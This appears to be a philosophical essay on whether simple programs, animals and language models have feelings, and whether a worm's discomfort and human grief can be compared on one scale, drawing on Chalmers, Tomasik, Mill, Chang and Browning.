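In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers makes the best-known argument that something as simple as Tomasik's programs could have experience. He considers a thermostat with three states and suggests that each state might come with a different simple experience. We could compare these to seeing all black, all white or all grey, but even those experiences are too complex, because a field of grey is still spread out in space.

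Chalmers reaches the thermostat by moving down from more complex systems. Dogs are surely conscious, and it is hard to deny that mice are. Lizards, fish and slugs perceive less, but each still makes many distinctions, so we would expect their experiences to become simpler rather than vanish. If experience stops somewhere, its simplest form would most naturally occur in a system that can make only one or two distinctions, such as a thermostat. Anyone who finds it absurd that a thermostat could have experience should be able to name something experience obviously requires that a mouse has and a thermostat lacks, but Chalmers can't find anything.

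In an earlier commentary, *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers considers the suggestion that simple systems lack consciousness because they aren't complex enough. He answers that complexity matters only because of what it makes possible. Living things, for example, need it to adapt and reproduce. Anyone who thinks that consciousness needs complexity should therefore say what the complexity is for. The usual candidates, such as the ability to report an experience or think about it, seem to exclude too much. A dog, for example, can probably see a ball without thinking about its own seeing.

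If this argument succeeds, it becomes easier to believe that a reinforcement-learning program feels something, but the argument supports only part of Tomasik's conclusion. Chalmers describes a very simple experience, not a very faint one, and an all-black experience could be as definite as any other. He also doesn't suggest that the thermostat's experience would be pleasant or unpleasant. If its experiences were neutral, the thermostat would be conscious but could not suffer.

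Chalmers also doubts that it can be indeterminate whether a system is conscious. He extends experience so far down partly for this reason, since any particular starting point seems arbitrary. But he says the question is very much open, and that simple systems may have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but can combine to form them.

### Consciousness as something we attribute

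Tomasik supports the idea of tiny feelings in another way. He believes that everything is physical and that "conscious" is a label we give to some physical processes. He compares this labelling to the way we see faces in people and animals, but also in clouds, toast and even two dots above a line. According to Tomasik, we have a similar "sentience classifier" that responds to learning, speech, flexible behaviour and having a brain. It responds strongly to a person, less strongly to a bird and hardly at all to a simple program.

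Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness* makes the same point by comparing asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Someone who knows the rock's size and shape, and what people do with it, has nothing left to discover about whether it is a table.

On this view, a program could be slightly conscious because things can resemble the clearest examples of consciousness more or less closely. "A very small amount" then describes how closely the program resembles a human or an animal in the respects we care about, and another person could reasonably care about different ones. It does not mean that each of the million programs in the table would contain a millionth of some quantity of feeling.

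The philosopher Steve Torrance, whom Tomasik quotes, objects that a person's own consciousness is an objective fact, so anyone who refuses to regard that person as conscious is making a factual mistake, not just a moral choice. Tomasik replies that we can't learn anything about other minds by pointing to our own experience. To call another mind "conscious", we have to mean something like "similar to this in relevant ways", which again requires comparing traits.

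The reply explains why we rely on resemblance when we judge other minds, but it doesn't show that being conscious is just a matter of resemblance. As with the coma patients, there can be a fact about whether something is conscious even when other people have only outward signs to judge by.

### Does a slight resemblance make a slight feeling?

A critic can accept that feeling comes in degrees and still deny that simple programs have a little of it. Traffic jams can be larger or smaller, but one car on an empty road is not a very small traffic jam. Cars must be organised in a certain way before we can ask how large the jam is. Feeling may likewise require some organisation that the program in the corridor lacks. If so, either the program feels nothing or the phrase "a little feeling" is meaningless when applied to it.

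Tomasik compares sentience to a symphony, which continues if one instrument drops out. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that sentience depends on one special ability. But it doesn't show that a single instrument playing one note is a symphony to a small degree, or that a very simple program, which has far fewer parts than an animal, feels a small amount.

Another objection is that the parallels between programs and animals hold only when we describe both very abstractly. Tomasik cites a definition of pain as an "aversive sensory experience" that leads to protective reactions and learned avoidance. A program can learn to avoid a penalty and, in an abstract sense, protect itself, but the definition also requires an experience, and whether a program has one is in dispute. Similarly, he suggests that a program that saves a record of its actions and prints it on request has a trivial form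 of reporting on its own thoughts, but a cash register also meets that standard.

Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines*, argues that simple machines could easily meet all eight criteria for crustaceans, and that people do many complex things unconsciously. Tomasik acknowledges this problem, noting that someone could program a robot to pass the mirror test, a common test of self-recognition, by making it touch its face whenever it detects a spot of dye. He proposes using many varied tests and looking at how a system passes them, but the program in the corridor would fail nearly all of them.

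Even the parallel with dopamine is weaker than it first appears. The program has a single error that can be positive or negative, while brains may use separate systems for reward and punishment. According to a review quoted in Tomasik's earlier essay, only a few dopamine cells fit the equation, and most respond to novelty, attention or arousal. He still thinks brains use some kind of reinforcement learning.

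Learning and feeling can probably also occur separately in people. We learn habits such as buttoning a shirt partly without being aware of it. In Parkinson's disease, the loss of dopamine makes it harder to learn from rewards, but patients clearly still have experiences. Tomasik uses the disease to argue that programs might matter even if they don't learn. But if people can do one without the other, a program's learning is weak evidence that it feels, which weakens his original case.

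If feeling doesn't require learning, it is hard to say which processes are too simple to feel. Tomasik accepts that his reasoning may extend to software that plans routes, and even to a protein that folds into the shape with the least energy, though he would give such things an extremely small weight. Which processes count may also depend on how we describe them. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives the example of a machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010, which is adding one and one if we read the digits in the usual direction, but turning 8 and 8 into 4 if we read them backwards. Tomasik proposes giving more weight to simpler interpretations, but he admits that this could make the simplest processes in physics matter most, because there are so many of them.

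### Why suffering may not be everywhere

Magnus Vinding, who also writes about reducing suffering, doubts that it is so widespread. His *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent* begins with people whose genetic conditions seem to prevent them from feeling pain or suffering. Their brains contain countless particles, living cells, electrical signals and many kinds of information processing. If any of these were enough to produce suffering, these people would suffer, and so would anyone who happens to feel fine at the moment.

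Someone might reply that these brains contain suffering the person can't detect. Vinding answers that the parts of the brain the person *is* aware of are also made of particles, cells and signals, yet involve no suffering.

Vinding also argues that suffering in animals depends on particular genes and brain structures. He compares it to wanting to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it with one's Instagram followers. Nobody thinks that an electron might have a faint version of this desire, because we know how much it involves. Vinding accepts that suffering is a much broader category, but it may still require more than we realise.

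These arguments make a strong case against suffering in electrons and bacteria, Vinding's main targets. They don't rule out neutral experiences in simple systems such as Chalmers's thermostat. Vinding thinks suffering is unlikely in systems that lack even remote analogues of the brain structures involved in it, so the arguments' force against reinforcement-learning programs depends on what counts as an analogue. Tomasik could reply that a program's reward signal is a remote one. But people who can't feel pain presumably still learn from rewards, which suggests that reward learning alone does not produce suffering.

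Vinding adds that we can decide what to do without ruling out tiny suffering in simple systems. We only need to ask whether it is probable and weighty enough to compete with the suffering of animals and people, and he thinks it is not.

### Artificial systems that are not simple

Many recent artificial systems are far more complex than a program in a corridor, but they are not complex in the way animals are. Schwitzgebel argues in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* that if artificial systems can be conscious, some could be borderline cases. Global workspace theory usually treats broadcasting in the human brain as all-or-nothing, but an engineer could build a machine in which information about movement reaches one group of systems and information about speech reaches another, with few links between the groups. If a signal reached half of the machine's systems, there might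 be no fact about whether the machine was conscious of it.

A borderline case of feeling is different from both a small amount of feeling and a small chance of it. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), also by Schwitzgebel, discusses systems that are uncertain rather than borderline cases, because they might have humanlike consciousness or none, depending on which theory is right.

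The company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal patterns that represent emotion concepts, and that changing them changes what the model does. It called these "functional emotions" because they work somewhat like emotions, but did not claim that the model feels them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed, because the patterns affect the model's output but don't reorganise its attention, motivation and speed of decision as an emotion does in an animal.

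Other researchers have found similar patterns across languages (*Emotions Where Art Thou*, 2025) and have used them to control the emotional tone of a model's writing. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model towards joy left its text fluent, but pushing it towards anger produced garbled swearing. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of control in nine small models, including the old and very small GPT-2. The measured effect on an emotion ranged from 17 in one model to 7,591 in another. Much of that difference came from how each model's internal activity is arranged rather than how strongly it represents emotion, so the numbers don't measure amounts of emotion.

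Scientists still disagree about whether any such system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out a framework for assessing consciousness in artificial systems, though Anil Seth, who co-wrote it, is highly sceptical that they are conscious. If language models do feel something, "a small amount" may be a poor description of it. A language model can write in detail about a sister's regret and the dread of a birthday, but it has no body that can be injured or go hungry. Its feelings might be complex without being intense, or might not belong to a single point of view, and imagining a fainter version of what a person or a bee feels would not reveal what they were like.

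## When are two feelings too different in kind to compare?

Someone who weighs one human against 390 chickens, or credits a program with a millionth of a burn, assumes that feelings in very different creatures are amounts of one thing. Critics reject the assumption, however carefully anyone chooses the numbers. They think that asking what fraction of the woman's grief a worm feels under the laser is like asking what fraction of a field's area a rope's length is. Their argument has four steps:

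1. The worm's feeling, if it has one, and the woman's grief are quantities of different kinds.
2. Quantities of different kinds have no ratio, just as no number of metres makes a square metre.
3. To call one feeling a thousandth of another is to state a ratio.
4. So the claim that the worm has a thousandth of a human feeling says nothing, true or false.

The four steps don't rule out one feeling being greater than the other, because things can be ranked without having a ratio. For example, an A is a better mark than a C, even though nobody can say how many times better it is.

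The word "incommensurable" has at least four senses, which allow different comparisons.

| Sense of "incommensurable" | Example | Can one be greater than the other? | Do they have a ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unit fits into both a whole number of times | The side and the diagonal of a square | Yes | Yes, but not one of whole numbers |
| They have different dimensions | A length and an area | No | No |
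| No finite number of one equals the other | Silver and gold medals, in a table that counts golds first | Yes | No |
| Neither is greater, and they are not equal | A career in law and a career in music | Not for pairs like this one | No |

### The side and the diagonal

The oldest sense of "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. If a square has sides one metre long, its diagonal is √2 metres, or about 1.414. No unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both lengths. Suppose one did, and take the largest such unit, so that the diagonal contains *p* units, the side contains *q*, and *p* and *q* have no common factor. By Pythagoras's theorem, *p*² = 2*q*², so *p* is even. If we write *p* as 2*r*, then *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* is even too. But then *p* and *q* share a factor of two, which contradicts the assumption.

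The diagonal is still longer than the side, and we can calculate how much longer to as many decimal places as we like. Under Euclid's test, two magnitudes have a ratio if some multiple of each exceeds the other. The diagonal and side meet this test, since two sides together are longer than the diagonal. If feelings were incommensurable only in this sense, "a thousandth" might be slightly inexact, but it would still make sense.

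### Metres and square metres

Suppose a rope is 3 metres long and a carpet covers 9 square metres. The carpet has the larger number. In kilometres and square kilometres, the rope measures 0.003 and the carpet 0.000009, so the rope has the larger number. Neither object has changed, so we can't use the order of the numbers to decide which is greater.

Switching to a unit of length *k* times smaller multiplies the number for a length by *k* and the number for an area by *k*², so the ratio of a length to an area changes with the unit. But a 9-metre rope is three times as long as a 3-metre rope whatever the unit.

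The critics need this sense of "different in kind". If the worm's feeling differs from the woman's grief as a length differs from an area, it makes no sense to call the feeling a thousandth of her grief, or even less than her grief. But the critics need a reason to think the two feelings differ in this way, and it isn't enough that they are very unlike each other. The width of a hair and the length of a motorway are also very unlike, but they can be compared because both are lengths.

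Grief has many more parts than a simple feeling, but that doesn't settle whether the two can be compared. A carpet has an area as well as a length, and we can still compare its length with the rope's. Grief likewise has a duration and an intensity, along with its memories and its object. The first step treats the woman's grief as one quantity, when it may be an event with many quantities.

When people compare feelings, they can mistakenly compare a rate with a total. A kettle may draw 2,000 watts, which is a rate, and a refrigerator may use five kilowatt-hours in a week, which is a total. We can't say which uses more until we decide whether to compare rates or totals. How bad a feeling is at one moment is like a rate, while the suffering in a month of grief is like a total, since it depends on both intensity and duration. Comparing one moment of a worm's pain with a whole month of grief therefore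 mixes the two. We can avoid this by comparing either how bad each feeling is at one moment or the total suffering in each.

Ordinary speech contains the same distinction. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) note how odd it is to ask whether a seminar is at least as long as Fifth Avenue, because "long" refers to time in one case and space in the other. It is just as odd to say that someone is as old as she is tall. But a chasm can be wider than a plank is long, since width and length are both distances. We need to know whether "bad" has one meaning when we say that heat feels bad to the worm and grief feels bad to the woman, or two, as "long" does for the seminar and the avenue.

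### Haydn and the oyster

On another view, some feelings are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser kind could make up for losing the greater. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. His test is to ask people who know two pleasures well. If they prefer one even when it brings more discontent, and would not give it up "for any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", it is the higher pleasure. Mill thought the pleasures of intellect, imagination and moral feeling pass this test when compared with bodily pleasures.

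If higher and lower pleasures were like gold and silver medals in a table that counts golds first, we would always know which was greater, but we couldn't say how many times greater. Length, like most familiar quantities, is different, because enough millimetres laid end to end will exceed a light year.

*Haydn and the Oyster* (Crisp, 1997) gives the best-known test of whether pleasures behave like medals. An angel offers a soul in heaven a choice of two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, enjoys success and friendship, and dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. To get rid of the oyster life, the angel offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

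Suppose a year of Haydn's life is worth 10,000 oyster years. An oyster's life would then be worth more than Haydn's 77 years if it lasted more than 770,000 years. A rate less favourable to the oyster would only increase the number of years needed. Someone who would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived seems to deny that any such rate exists.

Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, describes how the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life of a million years, full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, with the life of an oyster-like creature that had "very little consciousness" and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart held that the second life would be better if it lasted long enough, and would eventually be a million times better.

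Kraut disagrees and considers four places where McTaggart might have gone wrong:

- The oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts, so its good moments don't add up to a better and better life.
- After a certain time, further pleasure is no longer good for the oyster.
- Each further year adds something, but less than the year before, so the total approaches a limit.
- Human goods belong to a higher order, which means that enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

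If the value of an oyster's life has a limit however long it lasts, a person can prefer Haydn's life without thinking that the two differ in kind. Suppose the oyster's first year is worth 1 and each later year is worth 99 per cent of the one before. The total approaches 100 but never passes it. If Haydn's life is worth 500, the oyster's life is worth less at any length, yet its first year is still worth one five-hundredth of Haydn's life. So a person can refuse the oyster life at any length and still think that the two creatures' pleasures have a ratio. Such a person denies that the value of a life is the sum of what its moments would be worth on their own.

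The suggestion that the oyster's moments don't add up to a greater total is harder to accept, because by the same reasoning an hour of pain would be no worse for a worm than a minute.

Kraut prefers the idea of higher orders. He thinks it needs no further explanation, because our experience of the great human goods makes their superiority self-evident. He compares the oyster to a student who writes many C papers and is still inferior to one who writes fewer papers but earns As. But we judge students by the quality of their work, not the amount, so the comparison helps little with things that do add up.

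Mill's test has further problems when we apply it to a worm. It needs judges who have experienced both kinds of pleasure, but people have had simple pleasures only as human beings, never as worms. The test also covers only amounts of pleasure that the judges are capable of experiencing, and no human can experience a million years of anything. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill’s Conception of Utility*, argues that Mill lets us trade quality against quantity, as we do with wine, so higher pleasures aren't always preferable. If that reading is right, Mill never denied that some amount of a lower pleasure could be worth as much as a higher one.

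Even on the stricter reading, Mill's claim is about which pleasure is more worth having, and he says it holds regardless of intensity. He could accept that a warm bath gives a stronger pleasure than a sonnet. He also says that a being with higher faculties is probably capable of "more acute suffering" than one of an inferior type, which compares the intensity of feeling in very different minds. Mill therefore doesn't support the critics' claim that such comparisons are meaningless.

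### From Haydn to the oyster in small steps

A step-by-step argument challenges the belief that no amount of oyster pleasure could equal Haydn's. It starts with a hundred hypothetical kinds of pleasure, from Haydn's best (kind 1) to the oyster's (kind 100), each only slightly less good than the one before.

1. Between neighbours, a longer pleasure of the slightly lower kind is better than a shorter one of the higher kind. Let us say that twice as long is always enough.
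2. If one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
3. Two hours of kind 2 are therefore better than one hour of kind 1, four hours of kind 3 are better still, and so on down the series.
4. So 2⁹⁹ hours of the oyster's pleasure are better than one hour of Haydn's.

That is about five million billion times the age of the universe, but it is finite. A number larger than two would make it longer but still finite.

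Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first two steps. Some philosophers, such as Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, reject the second. Dorr and colleagues side with the majority, who find that step more convincing than the supposed counterexamples. Rejecting the first step seems to require saying that, somewhere in the series, no amount of one pleasure can match an hour of another that is barely better. This is much like saying that creature 412,306 feels nothing while creature 412,307 feels something.

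Putting an upper limit on the value of each kind of pleasure is a way to reject the first step without any such jump. Suppose that the value of kind 1 approaches 100 as its duration increases, the value of kind 2 approaches 99, and so on down to the oyster's, which approaches 1. A long enough stretch of kind 1 is worth 99.5, which no amount of kind 2 can match, although the two kinds differ only slightly.

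A drawback of this view is that after a long time, another year of pleasure adds almost nothing. That may be tolerable within a single life, but it is much harder to believe when each new experience belongs to a new creature, because pain is just as bad for the billionth worm as it was for the first.

### Very large numbers of very simple beings

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) considers what follows if we add up the faint pleasures of enormous numbers of creatures. The title is a pun on the "repugnant conclusion", a problem the philosopher Derek Parfit raised about human populations. A world of two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each contains nearly twice as much pleasure as a world of one million people with a million units each, and many people would agree that it is better. We can keep doubling the population and removing one unit from each person until everyone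 has a single unit. The last world contains vastly more pleasure than the first, though each person in it has very little.

Sebo replaces the last population with ants. On his assumptions, a human has more pleasure than an ant, but enough ants would have more in total than a smaller number of humans. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total should then prefer the world of ants, other things being equal. Sebo extends the reasoning to microbes and possible future artificial systems. He cites an estimate that the Earth contains between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, mostly in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes (roundworms). Each nematode is very unlikely to feel anything, but there are so many that they might still matter a great deal in total.

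Sebo accepts the conclusion in theory, but he thinks utilitarians could often avoid acting on it in practice, because people know little about how to give insects good lives and because humanity's survival may matter more for the welfare of all beings in the long run. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, agree that certain ethical principles would require us to rank humanity's interests far below those of other beings. They recognise that a reader could find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

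Sebo mentions that someone could avoid the conclusion that the ants' pleasure outweighs the humans' by denying that pleasure and pain are all that matters. This might allow them to say that human and ant welfare can't be compared, but they would have to decide which sense of "incommensurable" they mean. If the feelings differ in dimension, neither can outweigh the other, so even a trillion ants in agony don't outweigh one person's mild toothache. If human feelings instead rank above ant feelings as gold medals rank above silver, the toothache always comes first, however many ants are suffering. Both results are as hard to accept as the original conclusion.

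An unwelcome total is weak evidence about the feelings being added. It may show that we shouldn't rank worlds by adding up welfare, as people who object to Parfit's human populations often conclude. They don't infer that a person with one unit of pleasure has a different kind of pleasure from a person with a million.

### Neither worse nor equal

Two options can also be hard to compare because each is better in a different way. Ruth Chang, developing an argument of Joseph Raz's, imagines someone who judges that a certain career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than a certain career as a lawyer. Adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary slightly improves that career but doesn't seem to make it better than the lawyer's, whereas it would have if the two careers had been exactly equal.

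The argument works equally well for bad feelings. Suppose the woman has to choose between another week of grief and an hour with a badly burned hand:

1. The burn is not worse than the grief, and the grief is not worse than the burn.
2. A burn that hurts for one second less is less bad than the original burn.
3. The shorter burn is still not less bad than the grief.
4. If the original burn and the grief were equally bad, the shorter burn would be less bad than the grief.
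5. So they are not equally bad.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they can be compared by a fourth relation, parity, which is neither "better", "worse" nor "equal". *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (Chang 1997) defends the general view that no two things of value are incomparable and that there are more ways of comparing them than people usually suppose. One consideration in favour of parity is that a very slight burn is clearly less bad than the grief. If we lengthen the burn one second at a time, it would be strange if a single extra second made the two incomparable.

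Dorr and colleagues defend the more traditional view that one of the three ordinary answers (more, less or equal) is always correct. They rely on inferences that seem obviously valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better." Likewise, if the pain of a scratch isn't as bad as the pain of a burn, the pain of the burn is worse. If two pains could be unequal without either being worse, that inference would sometimes lead from a truth to a falsehood. The pattern seems valid even with invented adjectives, which suggests that its validity comes from the logic of words like "more" and "as".

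Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl allow that comparisons are often vague. On their view, the burn must be worse than the grief, less bad, or equally bad, but there may be no determinate answer as to which. This would explain why the woman can't choose and why removing one second doesn't help her. But an inference may seem valid because we nearly always use it on things that are easy to compare. In a companion paper, they grant that readers who dislike the consequences of their principle may take those consequences as further reasons to reject it.

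Neither side in this dispute gives the critics the support they need. The burn and the grief both belong to one human being, so the difficulty of comparing them has nothing to do with simple minds. Someone who agrees with Raz or Chang can still rank clear cases, such as a worm's slight discomfort and the worst day of the woman's life, provided that "bad" has one meaning for both. The principle that Dorr and colleagues defend applies only when a word keeps the same meaning throughout, so the seminar and Fifth Avenue examples don't refute it. But the principle doesn't establish whether "bad" has the same meaning for the worm and the woman.

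If the small-improvement argument is right, there are pairs of bad experiences that are not equally bad even though neither is worse. A single scale of numbers then can't represent how bad every experience is overall, even within one person's life, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

### What a brick and a symphony have in common

Nobody can say whether a brick is greater than a symphony. But a 2.5-kilogram brick is five times as heavy as a half-kilogram printed score of the symphony, regardless of the score's harmonies, themes and history.

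This suggests a reply to the critics. The worm's feeling and the woman's grief may have little in common as wholes, but each might be unpleasant to some degree. If so, we can compare how unpleasant they are without comparing the memories, the dread and the thoughts about what kind of sister she was. These can make her grief more painful, but the added pain is part of how unpleasant the grief is. To say that the worm has "a thousandth of a human feeling" would then be a careless way of saying that its feeling is a thousandth as unpleasant as some particular human one.

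A critic could object that the weight of a symphony's score has nothing to do with why anyone cares about the symphony. The unpleasantness of grief obviously matters, but it may not be all that matters. Kraut argues that pleasure is only one ingredient of a good experience. If we looked forward to hearing a famous orchestra and someone gave us the pleasure without the sound, we would be deeply disappointed. Someone who agrees with Kraut can accept that different feelings share valence but deny that valence is the whole value of an experience.

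The reply also establishes less than it may seem to. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, asks whether "felt intensity" refers to a single respect in which experiences vary. It also points out that saying how good or bad a life is overall requires a ratio scale. That is a strong demand, which even everyday temperature scales don't meet. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is warmer than a day at 10, but it isn't twice as warm, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

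Valence may have a natural zero in neutral experiences such as looking at a grey wall. But a zero and a ranking don't give us ratios, because we would also need to know what makes one pain twice as bad as another. So the worm's feeling could be definitely less unpleasant than the woman's without being any particular fraction of it.

### Is valence one quantity in all creatures?

A brick and a musical score can be compared by mass because mass is the same quantity in both. Whether valence is the same quantity in a worm and a human depends on what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant, and philosophers give two main kinds of answer.

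On the felt-quality view, pleasant experiences share a pleasant feel, and unpleasant ones share an unpleasant feel. The usual objection is that nobody can find this common feel. The pleasures of a hot bath, a good joke and a finished crossword seem to have nothing in common except that we like them. Mill thought that neither pains nor pleasures are "homogeneous", and that pain is always different in kind from pleasure.

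A defender of such comparisons can liken unpleasantness to loudness. A violin and a drum have no note or tone in common, and nobody hears loudness on its own, but one can still be louder than the other. If unpleasantness is like that, there is a fact about whether the worm's feeling is more or less unpleasant than the woman's, even if nobody could ever discover it.

On the attitude view, an experience is unpleasant because the creature that has it dislikes it or wants it to stop. This explains what very different pleasures have in common, but it makes comparisons between creatures harder. What a creature will give up to avoid an experience shows only how much it wants to avoid it relative to its other wants. Two creatures might each make avoiding an experience their top priority, and we still couldn't tell which of them dislikes it more. If the strength of a dislike is only its rank among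 a creature's own priorities, there is no common scale for comparing it across creatures.

A supporter of the attitude view could answer that a desire has a strength of its own, apart from its rank among the person's other desires. We naturally think that a person with mild desires differs from a person with fierce ones, even if both make the same choices. But the supporter must then either accept that this difference is felt, which means relying on the rival view's idea of a felt quantity, or explain what else the difference is.

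*Mind and Value* names two more specific theories that face the same problem. According to evaluativism, an unpleasant experience represents something as bad, and according to imperativism, it works like a command to make something stop. A worm's nervous system might represent a hot patch as bad to the highest degree it can, or give the command to escape priority over every other command. Whether this badness or urgency matches that of a human emergency depends on whether the worm's scale and the human's have the same units, and neither theory settles that without further assumptions.

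Trade-offs like the one that rats made between cold and sugar don't settle whether two feelings can be compared either. A haircut and a melon can both cost £5 without sharing any physical quantity that makes them worth the same. A brain might likewise put cold and sweetness on one scale to choose between them, without the two producing different amounts of any single feeling.

If insects and vertebrates inherited valence from a common ancestor, that would be some reason to think it is the same quantity in both. But if they evolved it separately, that wouldn't show that there are two quantities. Insects and birds evolved wings separately, and we can still compare their wingspans in millimetres.

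Human emotions are also harder to compare because they are often mixed. The woman may remember a childhood holiday with her brother and feel glad and bereft at once. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* allows for options that combine a good feature with a bad one and are not positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall. If some of her memories are like that, they have no overall valence to compare with the worm's. We might still be able to compare their painful side with what the worm feels.

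The answer also depends on what we want to compare. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, note that if welfare consists of experiences such as pleasure and pain, comparing two creatures may mean comparing how much of each they can have. If it consists of getting what one wants, we have to compare how far their desires are satisfied or frustrated. If it consists of flourishing as the kind of living thing one is, as Christine Korsgaard and others argue, the welfare of different forms of life is more likely to be incomparable. Someone could accept this last view and still think that one creature's pain is stronger than another's, since pain would then be only part of welfare.

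The felt-quality view therefore offers the best basis for comparing the worm's feeling with the woman's. It remains disputed, and the failure to find a feel common to all pleasures counts against it. But the critics can't assume it is false, because the first step of their argument is plausible only if the two feelings share no quantity.

### What the argument rules out

The critics are right that summing up a whole experience in one number requires deciding how much each part counts. Suppose we give an intense burn 9 for intensity and 1 for complexity, and a day of grief 6 for intensity and 9 for complexity. If both count equally, the grief scores 15 and the burn 10. If intensity counts four times as much, the burn scores 37 and the grief 33. Nothing in the two experiences determines which weighting is correct. The phrase "a thousandth of a human feeling" has this problem, and it also doesn't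 specify which human feeling.

Two kinds of comparison avoid the problem. We can compare feelings in a single respect they share, such as duration or, if the felt-quality view is right, unpleasantness. We can also rank one feeling above another when it exceeds the other in every respect. If the woman's grief is more intense, longer and more complex than anything the worm feels when it backs away from the laser, then her grief is the greater feeling whatever weights we choose. The same idea gave a partial order among minds, and it has the same limits here. If her grief is faint one day and the worm meets a very hot pulse, the worm's feeling might be more intense, and then neither feeling would exceed the other in every respect.

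Even if one feeling is greater than another in every respect, there may be no answer to how many times greater it is as a whole. A woman's grief might be ten times as intense as a worm's pain and last hundreds of thousands of times as long, but there may be no number for how many times more complex it is. A claim has to be narrower to be true or false, such as that the worm's pain is a thousandth as unpleasant as the woman's grief at its worst. Even that claim is meaningful only if unpleasantness is the same quantity in both of them and has a ratio scale.

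## Can human and animal feeling be put on one scale?

Even if a worm's discomfort and a woman's grief are both unpleasant, and unpleasantness is the same quantity in both, someone would still have to find out how much of it each contains. Economists ran into this problem when comparing people. Many had argued that moving money from the rich to the poor increases total satisfaction, because an extra pound matters less to a person who already has plenty. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, replied that this doesn't follow from anything economists can observe. We might see that a rich man prefers a second car to a holiday and that a poor man prefers bread to tobacco. These choices show how each man ranks his own options, but not whether the car gives more satisfaction than the bread, and neither man can look into the other's mind to check.

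Jeremy Bentham wanted governments to aim for the greatest total happiness, but he saw the difficulty of adding one person's happiness to another's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) begins with his remark that we might as well "pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

Mises Wire points out that Robbins didn't call such comparisons meaningless in his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, though people often take him to have said so. In the comment, he describes the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod as very slender. He also tells of a high-caste Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't see how to prove him wrong by the methods that settle other disputes. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long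 as nobody called this a scientific finding.

People compare feelings all the time, as when a parent decides which of two crying children to pick up first. They can do this partly because human bodies are alike and partly because people can describe what they feel. Most economists nevertheless came to accept that every mind is "totally inscrutable" to others, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

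### When two people say "very strong"

Descriptions can mislead, however. The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk studied how people taste a bitter chemical called PROP. Some people hardly notice it, while others, whom she called "supertasters", find it intensely bitter. She estimated that about a quarter of people are supertasters. Many other foods also taste stronger to them.

A questionnaire might ask people to rate a taste from "very weak" to "very strong", but those words don't stand for a fixed intensity. A large mouse is much smaller than a small elephant because "large" means large for a mouse. Similarly, people who call a taste very strong mean that it is strong compared with other tastes they know. If a supertaster experiences every taste more intensely than another person does, the two may give a drink the same rating while having very different sensations.

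Bartoshuk's solution was to ask people to match tastes to something unrelated, such as the loudness of a sound. Suppose two people both call a cola "very sweet", but one matches its sweetness to a tone of 80 decibels and the other to a tone of 90. Adding ten decibels makes a tone sound roughly twice as loud. If both people hear loudness the same way, the cola tastes about twice as sweet to the second person, although they gave it the same rating.

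The method assumes that both people hear the tones as equally loud. The second person might taste the cola just as the first does but hear tones more faintly. Comparing large groups helps, because there is no reason to expect supertasters to have unusual hearing, and individual differences in hearing should average out. But the researcher still has to assume that the groups are similar in one sense, such as hearing, to discover that they differ in another, such as taste. Nobody has found a sensation that we could safely assume is equally strong in a human and a bee.

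### Paddy, Sneezy and the crayfish

Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, imagines a zoo manager who can buy either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. The manager can measure each animal's reaction, such as changes in its behaviour or heart rate. But a larger reaction may mean that an animal feels more, or only that it shows more of what it feels. The same data fit both explanations, and any mixture of them.

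Browning illustrates this with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose we give them yabbies (small Australian crayfish) and combine their calls and heart rates into a single score. We also record the highest and lowest scores each otter ever has. The scores are imaginary, and the last row is calculated from the others.

| | Paddy | Sneezy |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the worst conditions | 15 | 2 |
| Score when given yabbies | 200 | 100 |
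| Score in the best conditions | 350 | 180 |
| How far the yabbies take the otter from its worst to its best | 55 per cent | 55 per cent |

If we assume that both otters react equally to a given amount of pleasure, Paddy enjoys the yabbies twice as much as Sneezy does. If we assume instead that both can feel equally good and equally bad, they enjoy the yabbies equally and Paddy is just more expressive. Browning calls these "similarity assumptions". Each gives a definite answer, but we can't tell from the scores which one to make.

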